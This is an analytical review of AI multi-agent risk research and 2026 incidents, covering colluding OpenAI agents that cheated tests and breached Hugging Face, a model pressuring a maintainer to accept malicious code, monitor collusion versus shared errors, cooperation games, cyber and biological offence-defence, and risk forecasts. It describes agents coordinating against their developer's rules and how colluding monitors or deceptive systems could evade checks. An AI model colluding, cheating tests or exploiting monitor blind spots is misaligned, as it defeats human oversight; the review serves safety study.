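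OpenAI had also weakened the usual safeguards for the test. It later found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure in the same test. Even so, Cotra (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with cheating by AI six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra worries that a future group of agents could hide inside an AI company, recruit newer models and gradually take control of AI development. The July agents were far from this in one respect, because they were trying to pass a test and made little effort to hide from people. But they were numerous enough, and willing enough to help one another, for such a plan.

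### Safe one by one, unsafe together

The Cooperative AI Foundation analysed the attack alongside two other incidents in August. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues that a group of agents can be dangerous even if each one looks safe. The clearest example is a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group, GTG-1002, used Claude to divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents. Monitoring failed because the tasks were harmful only in combination. But people directed the campaign, so it is an example of misuse and does not show that the agents had harmful aims.

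In the other incident, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model pressured the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

The OpenAI agents were less clearly safe individually. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The group made the cheating worse by giving its members new methods and a reason to continue, since others were cheating too. Testing agents one at a time would not have shown how far they would go as a group. Anderson says AI companies' published safety evaluations include very few tests of groups.

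Anderson also worries that something in a shared environment, such as a message in a company's code repository, could make many agents misbehave at once. This could happen in a distributed world too, because agents with different owners read the same websites and use the same public software. But Anderson cites research that found that it is currently easy to stop harmful ideas from spreading between agents.

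### Shared error or collusion?

When two monitors both fail to raise an alarm, they may have missed the same problem, or they may have detected it and colluded not to report it. Shared errors can occur without any contact or intention. Current studies of model similarity measure shared errors, so they can't show how likely collusion is. The July attack was collusion, because the agents knowingly worked together against OpenAI's rules.

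Gorbett and colleagues describe one way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a tester asks two models separately whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The test can't detect wrong answers that are logically consistent, so colluding models could evade it by keeping their answers consistent.

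The remedies also differ. Blocking unauthorised messages would have made the July attack much harder, but it wouldn't fix a gap in every monitor's training. Better training could close that gap without making a colluding monitor report misbehaviour. Anderson recommends using monitors from a different model family, partly because whatever makes one copy misbehave may affect the others. Gorbett and colleagues tested judgments of fact, not loyalty, so their results don't refute this advice.

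Shared errors can also make deliberate deception easier. Suppose every monitor misses the same 5% of harmful actions. A system that fails by accident will get past them 5% of the time, but a system that learns which actions they miss can choose those every time. The average error rates in these studies could therefore greatly understate the danger from a capable misaligned system.

### Can models still catch each other?

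In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that today's models can monitor one another because their failures stay tied to their own tasks. The July attack partly supports this, since the agents mainly aimed to pass their tests. But agents with different tasks also began to work for the group, sometimes putting it ahead of their own tasks. This makes Barak's assumption less secure, although the attack doesn't show that a monitor would have joined in, because none of the agents was serving as one.

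OpenAI's monitors, which read the reasoning that models write down as they work, offer better evidence for Barak's view. OpenAI wasn't running them on these tests, but when it later tried its current monitoring system on the records, it concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI already knew what to look for when it ran this check, and the agents had discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, which future systems might not do.

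Wijk and colleagues reviewed the records of about 1,300 agents in six days, which they could not have done without help from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule that out.

Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents. Hugging Face had its own systems to protect and no reason to keep OpenAI's failure quiet. Those advantages came from separate ownership and would have existed even if both companies had used the same AI model to look for intruders.

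## Whether AI agents cooperate, and what makes them

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were nearly all copies of one model, and they helped each other without a contract or mediator. But agents that work for different people often have conflicting interests. To study whether such agents cooperate, researchers have AI models play simple games for points.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points and had the models play each other in every combination, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

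The four games, which include the prisoner's dilemma, are all social dilemmas. In the public goods game, three players can each pay into a pot that grows by half before they share it equally. A player who pays in $1 gets only 50 cents back, so each player earns more by keeping the money, although all three would gain if everyone contributed. In the trust game, a player decides whether to invest more money with a partner who may keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each set a price from $2 to $5, and the one with the lower price takes $2 from the other. Each wants to undercut the other, so both end up charging $2.

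The recent models defected almost every time when they played only once, with or without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated often. Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games. With repetition, the same models kept playing each other and could see the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed every round, but each model saw its new partner's record. In other versions, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which to use.

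The table gives the share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved, from 0% if everyone defected to 100% if everyone cooperated. The last column shows the results of a simulation where users kept switching to the models that earned the most.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
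| Reputation: the partner's own record | 32% | Not tested |
| Reputation: also the records of its past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Contracts and mediators worked best partly because one good proposal was often enough. In most cases the players unanimously approved at least one, and the best choice was then easy to see. But the experimenters' software enforced every agreement perfectly. Rival governments have no such enforcer, so the result for repetition may be more relevant to them.

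Cooperation fell sharply when partners kept changing. When models could see a partner's record, they cooperated less with one that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record. This is a problem for a distributed world because agents would often deal with strangers, and proposals such as *Distributional AGI Safety* rely on reputation.

Results from other experiments are more mixed. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), recent reasoning models cooperated about 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those who had a bad one. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people's cooperation fell from 56% to 29% when the experimenters shuffled partners, while most of the models tested stayed as cooperative as before or became more so. One of them,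 Qwen, cooperated in every round under both conditions, so it may not have been responding to the incentive that changed people's behavior.

Hendrycks worries that competition favours selfish AI, and in the selection results it did when there was no mechanism in place. GPT-4o earned less than the other models and lost its users, and what little cooperation there was nearly vanished. When cheating brought no advantage, selection favoured cooperation. However, the simulation could only choose among six existing models. Real developers would also train new ones, which might find ways to cheat that these six did not.

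### AI risks as two-player games

In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used stories about dangerous situations instead of abstract games. They started with 1,612 entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of AI risks. GPT-5.1 judged that 604 of these involved several parties making strategic choices. It matched each one to whichever of six two-player games fitted, then wrote the scenarios. After a quality check, 1,535 scenarios remained.

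In one of them, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons while a rival state faces the same choice. Each side would gain by building the weapons while the other held back, but both would be worse off if both built them than if neither did. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment.

The table shows how often 15 models, each playing against itself, made the choices that gave the two players the highest combined payoff.

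| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by defecting | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, and a clash is terrible for both | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperating is best, but risky if the other might not | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both must pick the same option but prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
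| No conflict | Nothing: both want the same outcome | 28 | 100% |

The overall figure was 61%, but the models differed widely. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. When different models played each other, results were about six points worse on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. A user who cares only about winning therefore has a reason to avoid those models.

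Cobben and colleagues also tried five interventions on six models, which had started at 62%. A trusted mediator that recommended an action to each player raised that rate by 31 points. Contracts, the most effective mechanism in *CoopEval*, added only 3 points.

The two studies used the same names for different arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues' contracts changed the payoffs, and their mediators chose moves for any player that delegated to them. Cobben and colleagues added a description of each arrangement to the prompt, and their mediator only gave advice. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player that follows advice to cooperate still scores lower than it would by defecting, so part of the 31-point gain may reflect how readily models obey an adviser they have been told to trust.

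Contracts also did harm in games of chicken. A model that learned the other side would back down often pressed ahead, and the share of games ending in a clash rose from 6% to 38% with contracts. Non-binding messages raised it to 26%. A promise of restraint can therefore make a crisis worse if it persuades the other side that pushing harder is safe.

### Do models cooperate with models like themselves?

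Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine models a one-off prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, switching to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

These models mostly acted out of self-interest. In their written reasoning, they treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and at a high enough score cooperating earns more. They rarely expressed concern for the other player's welfare. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score because it reasoned that it couldn't influence the other player's decision. Oddly, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%.

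Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, and Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated when they learned only that a score existed. A dishonest agent could easily exploit this by claiming to be similar and then defecting. Cooperation based on similarity was also much harder to achieve with more than two players.

If AI systems run by rival states reasoned this way, they might avoid a war that neither could win. The same reasoning could lead an AI monitor to protect a system that resembles it. It also gives a model no particular reason to cooperate with people, whose decisions may be much less like its own. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AI systems could ally without communicating. The models' reasoning gives that argument only limited support, because they were playing for points and an experimenter had supplied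 the scores.

### Fisheries, kings and a bargaining contest

In GovSim, an earlier and richer simulation from 2024, several AI agents fish the same lake for up to 12 simulated months. They alternate between deciding how much to catch and talking freely, and the game ends early if the fish run out (*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller models consistently emptied the lake despite good intentions.

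The Concordia contest, held the same year, tested agents on unfamiliar social situations, including haggling over fruit, organising a strike and negotiating an alliance between two villages. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 25 teams entered and that their agents averaged 0.43 out of 1. Only five clearly beat a simple agent the organisers built for comparison. The agents were weak at persuasion and at discouraging antisocial behaviour. All of them ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small model even then, so the scores are weak evidence about today's systems.

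Newer models can manage a shared resource, at least among equals. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model drew money from a pool that doubled after each round, up to a limit. Five of the six models with detailed results kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The five included GPT-4o mini, so easier rules than GovSim's may explain some of the improvement.

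Borah then gave one agent more power. Among equals, the pool survived in 90% of runs on average. Survival fell to 47% when a "boss" could move last, after seeing what the others had taken, to 23% when a "king" could also take everything left, and to 13% when the king could also lie about the size of the pool. GPT-5 preserved the pool in every run as an equal or a boss, but in none as a king. Each setting had only five runs per model, but these results are some of the most direct experimental evidence that cooperation among AI agents depends on none of them being able to overrule the rest.

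Agents can also make their own rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents in a GovSim fishery propose laws as short computer programs and vote on them. When fish were plentiful, the share of runs that lasted to the end without anyone starving was 52.5% without lawmaking and 75% with it, although this difference could be due to chance. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, lawmaking hardly helped.

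Each of two changes raised the group survival rate in the scarce fishery from 2.5% to 27.5%. One was to have the models reason at length before acting, and every group that survived this way did so by expelling members. The other was to start the group with a reserve of 100 units, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. Although the survival rates were the same, an agent in a surviving group was more likely to be expelled by its partners under the first change.

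### Does better reasoning make models more selfish?

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that some reasoning models cooperate much less than their non-reasoning counterparts. In a one-off public goods game, GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 trials, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cooperated in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in all 100 trials without reasoning and in 2 of 100 with it. In repeated games, groups of four o1 agents earned 740 points on average, while groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932. Yet o1 earned more than its partners in mixed groups. Each user would therefore do better by choosing o1, but if everyone did, they would all earn less than if they had all chosen GPT-4o.

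Later evidence casts doubt on a general link between reasoning and selfishness. Even in Li and Shirado's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell only from 99 to 93. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models without reasoning also defect in one-off games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents reward and punish one another, and found that o1-mini contributed far less than older models. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned for longer, giving 9.3 of 20 tokens at the lowest setting and 12.6 at the highest. Its earnings still fell, to less than it would have had if nobody had contributed.

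The company that trained a model seems to affect how much it cooperates. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer explained more of the variation than size, reasoning ability or generation did. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. If training can move cooperation this far in either direction, developers can probably choose to raise it.

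Reasoning may mainly make models better at working out which choice benefits them most. That would explain why reasoning models defect in one-off games but cooperate under a good contract. It also fits the results in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, where reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents in a setting where they lost nothing by helping others. OpenAI's o3 still reasoned in favour of withholding help in 39% of its private notes, often because it treated information as something to trade. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

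### From games to real use

The wording of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories from their 490 prisoner's dilemmas and left only the numbers, models made the selfish choice 91% of the time on average. This may explain much of the gap between their results and the near-total defection that Tewolde and colleagues found in *CoopEval*. A bare game could therefore make a model look more selfish than it would be in a real negotiation. But many companies will tell their agents to get the best deal they can, which is close to the instruction agents received in *CoopEval*.

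Deployed agents may also remember far more than agents in most of these games. In one dilemma from *The Memory Curse* (2026), an open-weight OpenAI model cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% when it could see 80. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, cooperated almost every time in both cases.

Affonso points out that nobody has shown that these tendencies carry over to negotiations with real money at stake. None of the experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, and cooperation has changed so much between generations that older results are a poor guide to how those models behave. For now, the comparisons between mechanisms are more useful than any model's cooperation rate.

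For catastrophic risk, the last round of a game may matter more than the average. In Affonso's ten-round game, the models knew which round was the last. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine, then always defected in round ten, when nobody could punish it. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds. An AI system considering a takeover is like a player in the last round, because it expects no retaliation if it succeeds. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what such a system would do. Cooperation in the final round would be more reassuring, though 57% is far too low to rely on.

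### Who benefits when agents cooperate?

All these scores measure only the outcomes for the players. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers cooperate by both charging $5 when competition would have lowered the price to $2. *CoopEval* counts that as a success, but customers would call it price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues themselves warn that cooperation can harm outsiders and recommend using their research with caution.

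Players don't always share the gains fairly. Under contracts in *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of what it would have earned under full cooperation, which was possible because contracts can move money between players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned only 56%. Tewolde and colleagues attribute this to the model sometimes being "overly nice". People whose agents are too accommodating could lose out even when the total gain is large.

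The measure in *GT-HARMBENCH* also adds up the payoffs of only two parties. Civilians near the autonomous weapons count only to the extent that the minister's payoff reflects their safety. The safety of people outside the game depends on whether agents will turn down a deal that benefits them both at someone else's expense. Researchers could test this by adding a person who can be harmed by the outcome but has no choices in the game.

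## Whether wide access to AI helps defenders or attackers

Even if AI agents learn to deal fairly with one another, some people will use them to do harm. Wide access to AI gives more people the means both to attack and to protect themselves. Much of the dispute over distributing power is about which effect is larger, because misuse is the cause of catastrophe that distribution is most likely to make worse.

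Suppose each actor with a powerful AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. If *n* actors have such systems and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% a year for ten actors and 63% for a thousand. But defences that stop 99% of attempts would reduce the figure for a thousand actors to about 1%.

| Actors | No defences | Defences stop 90% | Defences stop 99% |
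|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

Giving AI to a hundred times as many actors adds no risk if it also improves defences enough to cut each attempt's chance of success to a hundredth. If defences improve less than that, the risk rises. This comparison holds only if all actors are equally dangerous, but a few malicious or reckless ones probably account for most of the risk, so wider access raises it most if it reaches them. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe each year adds up to almost 10% over a decade.

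### When one actor is enough

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that technology may reach a level at which something will almost certainly devastate civilisation by default. By "default", he means a world where states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so much that somebody would use any weapon available. His best-known example is "easy nukes", an imagined discovery that lets a few people cause destruction on the scale of a nuclear bomb.

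Bostrom thinks only far stronger policing and global governance could make such a world stable, which is an argument for concentrating power. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Government surveillance of everyone could stop a lone terrorist, but it could also make a dictatorship permanent. The hypothesis also covers disasters that humanity could recover from, since Bostrom counts the death of 15% of the world's people as devastation.

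Having many actors can be dangerous even when they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of altruists who can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgment, the group acts more often than it should, because the member who most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

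For example, suppose that releasing a certain AI model would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to release it has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. If their errors are independent, the chance that somebody releases it is 41% with five developers and 88% with 20. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the winner valued the item more than everyone else did and so may have paid too much. By the same logic, a developer should doubt its judgment if it is the only one that wants to release a model.

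*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone. Dissidents and inventors have often been right when most people around them disagreed. Giving everyone a veto also creates the opposite problem. If five regulators can each block a harmless model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, at least one will block it 41% of the time. Acting alone is most worrying when nobody can undo the action. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it the way a regulator can lift a ban.

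### More flaws, more attacks

Cybersecurity offers the most evidence so far about how AI affects attack and defence. By 13 November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published that year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

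Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws published in 2026. That share has stayed steady during the year, but the number of published flaws has doubled, so the number exploited has doubled too. VulnCheck had recorded 495 newly exploited flaws by the end of June and 1,363 by 13 November, so the monthly average rose from about 80 in the first half of the year to about 190 since. Better detection may explain some of the increase.

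Since 2025, the number of exploited flaws has grown more slowly than the number of published flaws. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 exploited flaws to its catalogue in 2025, or about 1.8% of that year's total. The 2026 figure was already about 50% higher with seven weeks of the year left. The fall in the exploited share is weak evidence that defenders are gaining, because the number of published flaws has grown partly through more organisations gaining the right to register them. The tracking site Zero Day Clock does not calculate the share for this reason.

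*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence that AI favors defenders. Attackers had exploited only 14 of 1,061 flaws researchers found with AI, about the same share as for other flaws. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, concluded that giving defenders advanced models was more likely to help them than to help attackers. But he also warned that attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public, and the figures since June suggest his caution was justified.

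Attackers are also getting faster. The median time between the publication of a flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers suspect attackers use AI less to discover new flaws than to study published repairs and work out what they fixed. If so, users need to install each repair before attackers learn to exploit the flaw it fixes. In November, attackers targeted flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, within 24 hours of their publication. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, watched them break into decoy servers that VulnCheck had set up. VulnCheck had also published many of those flaws.

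Attackers may be using AI to find new flaws too. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first case in which the company believes an attacker used AI to develop a way to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's makers. The attacker planned to use this method widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented that.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

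Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April, gives selected companies and open-source projects access to Anthropic's Mythos model so that they can find flaws before attackers do. By 2 November, Anthropic's public list for open-source software had 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

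These numbers make the programme look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 flaws for which developers have released a fix. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to the affected projects, because people have to check most findings first and can't keep up. The list also leaves out whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own products. Still, that is only about one fix for every eight reports.

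Even accurate reports can overwhelm the people who receive them. The programmer pancake maintains radare2, a tool with more than a million lines of code, alone and as a hobby. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes a single email with 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner, among which pancake found no false alarms. The project's rules call for fixing any known flaw within 24 hours. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, by contrast, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received.

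AI could also repair software flaws, but it has been worse at this than at finding them. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six complicated flaws under many different conditions. The models rarely succeeded completely, and often left some ways of exploiting a flaw open or changed how the program worked. Those models are no longer the best available, and six difficult flaws are a small sample, but automated repair will have to become reliable before it can keep up with automated discovery.

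### The October PHP emergency

In October, two critical flaws turned up in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. They could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The security firm Malwarebytes, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *PHP2Shell*, warned that the attacker might then steal data, alter the website or leave a hidden way back in.

Before a fix was ready, rumours spread that the details had leaked, and many sites went offline as a precaution. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October. Tsai also records that Amazon found an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days earlier. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers became much more active soon after the release. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* had found no sign of widespread break-ins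 by late October.

Defenders seem to have avoided a disaster, and the episode shows their greatest advantage in cybersecurity, which is that millions of people can copy a fix with almost no effort once someone has written it. But a fix protects only those who install it. The October release covered four recent versions of PHP, while many servers run older ones that probably have the same flaws. In November, another flaw reopened the same route for attackers, as Arghire reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026).

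None of this came close to a catastrophe. Most break-ins lead to stolen data or ransom demands, so counts of exploited flaws are weak evidence of how likely AI is to help somebody shut down a country's power grid. They are better evidence of whether defenders use their head starts.

### Why biology is different

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts and defenders stop each one with 99% probability. The chance that at least one succeeds is still 63%. A successful cyberattack usually disrupts one organisation for a short time, until it restores its backups and fixes the vulnerability, but a successful biological attack could start a pandemic.

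Biological defences also take longer to build than software defences, because they require physical facilities such as vaccine factories. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak recommends early detection of new viruses, rapid vaccine development, better protective equipment and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would have to pay for much of this before an attack, although it would also help against natural pandemics.

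Attackers also have to obtain materials, produce a weapon and spread it without anyone noticing, which is one reason such attacks have been very rare. Barak thinks a lack of knowledge is most likely to hold attackers back when the weapon is biological, so AI advice could make the most difference there. He is much less sure whether attack or defence has the advantage in biology than in cybersecurity. MIRI expects attack to keep the advantage. Humanity might recover even from a terrible pandemic, so evidence that AI makes pandemics more likely is not enough on its own to justify restricting access on grounds of doom.

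### Should developers release their best models?

The dispute is sharpest over open-weight models. In July 2026, Microsoft organised an open letter defending them, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the letter's argument that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", because they can fail or be misused in ways that outsiders can't detect. Open models let many more people look for faults and develop safeguards.

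Anthropic didn't sign, and three days later it published a reply warning that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks and that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States. It also said it had never called for a ban on open-weight models.

Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Anthropic sells access to closed models. The letter makes a good point about hidden failures, but people can have wide access to AI without open weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can offer it to the public, watch for misuse and block dangerous users. It can also cut off a hospital or newspaper that depends on the model. Users who have their own copy of the weights can't be cut off this way, but they can remove the company's safeguards.

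Barak expects AI to favour defenders in cybersecurity eventually. Companies have often neglected security because programmers' time is expensive and new features sell better. If AI makes programming cheap, companies can have both security and new features, and small organisations that can't afford security staff could have AI agents installing security fixes and watching their networks around the clock. He therefore thinks getting AI to defenders matters at least as much as keeping it from attackers, although he accepts that attackers may adopt it sooner.

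The evidence from 2026 is compatible with Barak's long-run view but shows how dangerous the transition could be. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make software harder to exploit than ever, but calls the period before that "a critical window of risk". A restricted release such as Glasswing is meant to give defenders a head start during that period. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, models as capable as the one Glasswing launched with in April will soon be available to everyone, while most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects remain unfixed.

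A longer delay would help only if people used it to make repairs. Barak makes a similar point about biology, where he sees models' refusals to answer dangerous questions as a way to gain time. Open-weight models keep improving, so refusals by closed models won't block access to dangerous knowledge forever.

Developers could release models that are good at finding software flaws but hold back any that give serious help with biological weapons. That would fit Barak's preference for narrow restrictions over reserving AI for a few. But a single release would defeat the biological restriction, so even a widely distributed world would need a central agreement covering every capable developer, including those in rival countries.

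## What forecasts say and which observations would change them

Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ widely, partly because forecasters answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events). In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. It gave one estimate for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and another for rapid progress, where AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work.

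Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses a late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people in February 2026, before a summit on existential risk. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners between April and July, 87% of whom had worked for the US government.

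In September, three Anthropic researchers spoke publicly about the risk that AI could kill everyone. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026), Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe this could happen by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed, and Samuel Marks said that senior employees are generally more worried than junior ones. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger, who gave the 10% estimate, considers the current risk low.

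The table gives the median answer for each group.

| Who answered | When | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, assuming slow progress | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, assuming rapid progress | May–June 2026 | The same | 10% |
| AI researchers | Late 2023 | Extinction or something similarly bad | 5% |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
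| National security practitioners | April–July 2026 | AI operates outside human control within ten years | 33% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |

The safety leaders' estimate is high partly because people who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one. One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views and given them memos promoting some of the risks the survey asked about. An organiser replied that attendees had voted on which memos to prioritise, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The group's estimates still ranged from 5% to 95%.

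The practitioners' 33% forecast is for an outcome much less serious than doom. Of those who answered, 87% gave at least a 10% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but only about a quarter gave a chance that high to an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2050. Most therefore seem to think people could lose control of some AI systems and recover. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited through professional networks, so their respondents may already have been interested in AI risk.

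The Forecasting Research Institute's question counts some events that are not doom, because humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 10% of people. It also leaves out a bloodless dictatorship and a gradual loss of control, which would be doom even if nobody died. The panel's forecast closest to a seizure of power concerns the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of them will become authoritarian by 2040.

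Small changes in a question can change the answer a lot. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends the methods of the AI researcher survey, acknowledges that the answers depend on framing choices that seem unimportant. The older *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* used a definition so broad that it technically included a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI could have prevented.

Some people also separate takeover from extinction. One commenter on the safety leaders' survey put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Together, these imply about a 9% chance of extinction through takeover. Someone could accurately quote the commenter's chance of disaster as either 35% or 9%, depending on whether "disaster" means takeover or extinction.

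Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also lists well-known individuals' estimates of the risk from AI, including 10–20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and up to 20% from Elon Musk. Dario Amodei's 25% was for things going "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use 10% to mean that they are enormously uncertain. Such a figure is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it is too rough to tell us whether distributing power would raise the risk by two percentage points or lower it by two.

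### How have the forecasters scored?

The best available record comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had answers when it was published.

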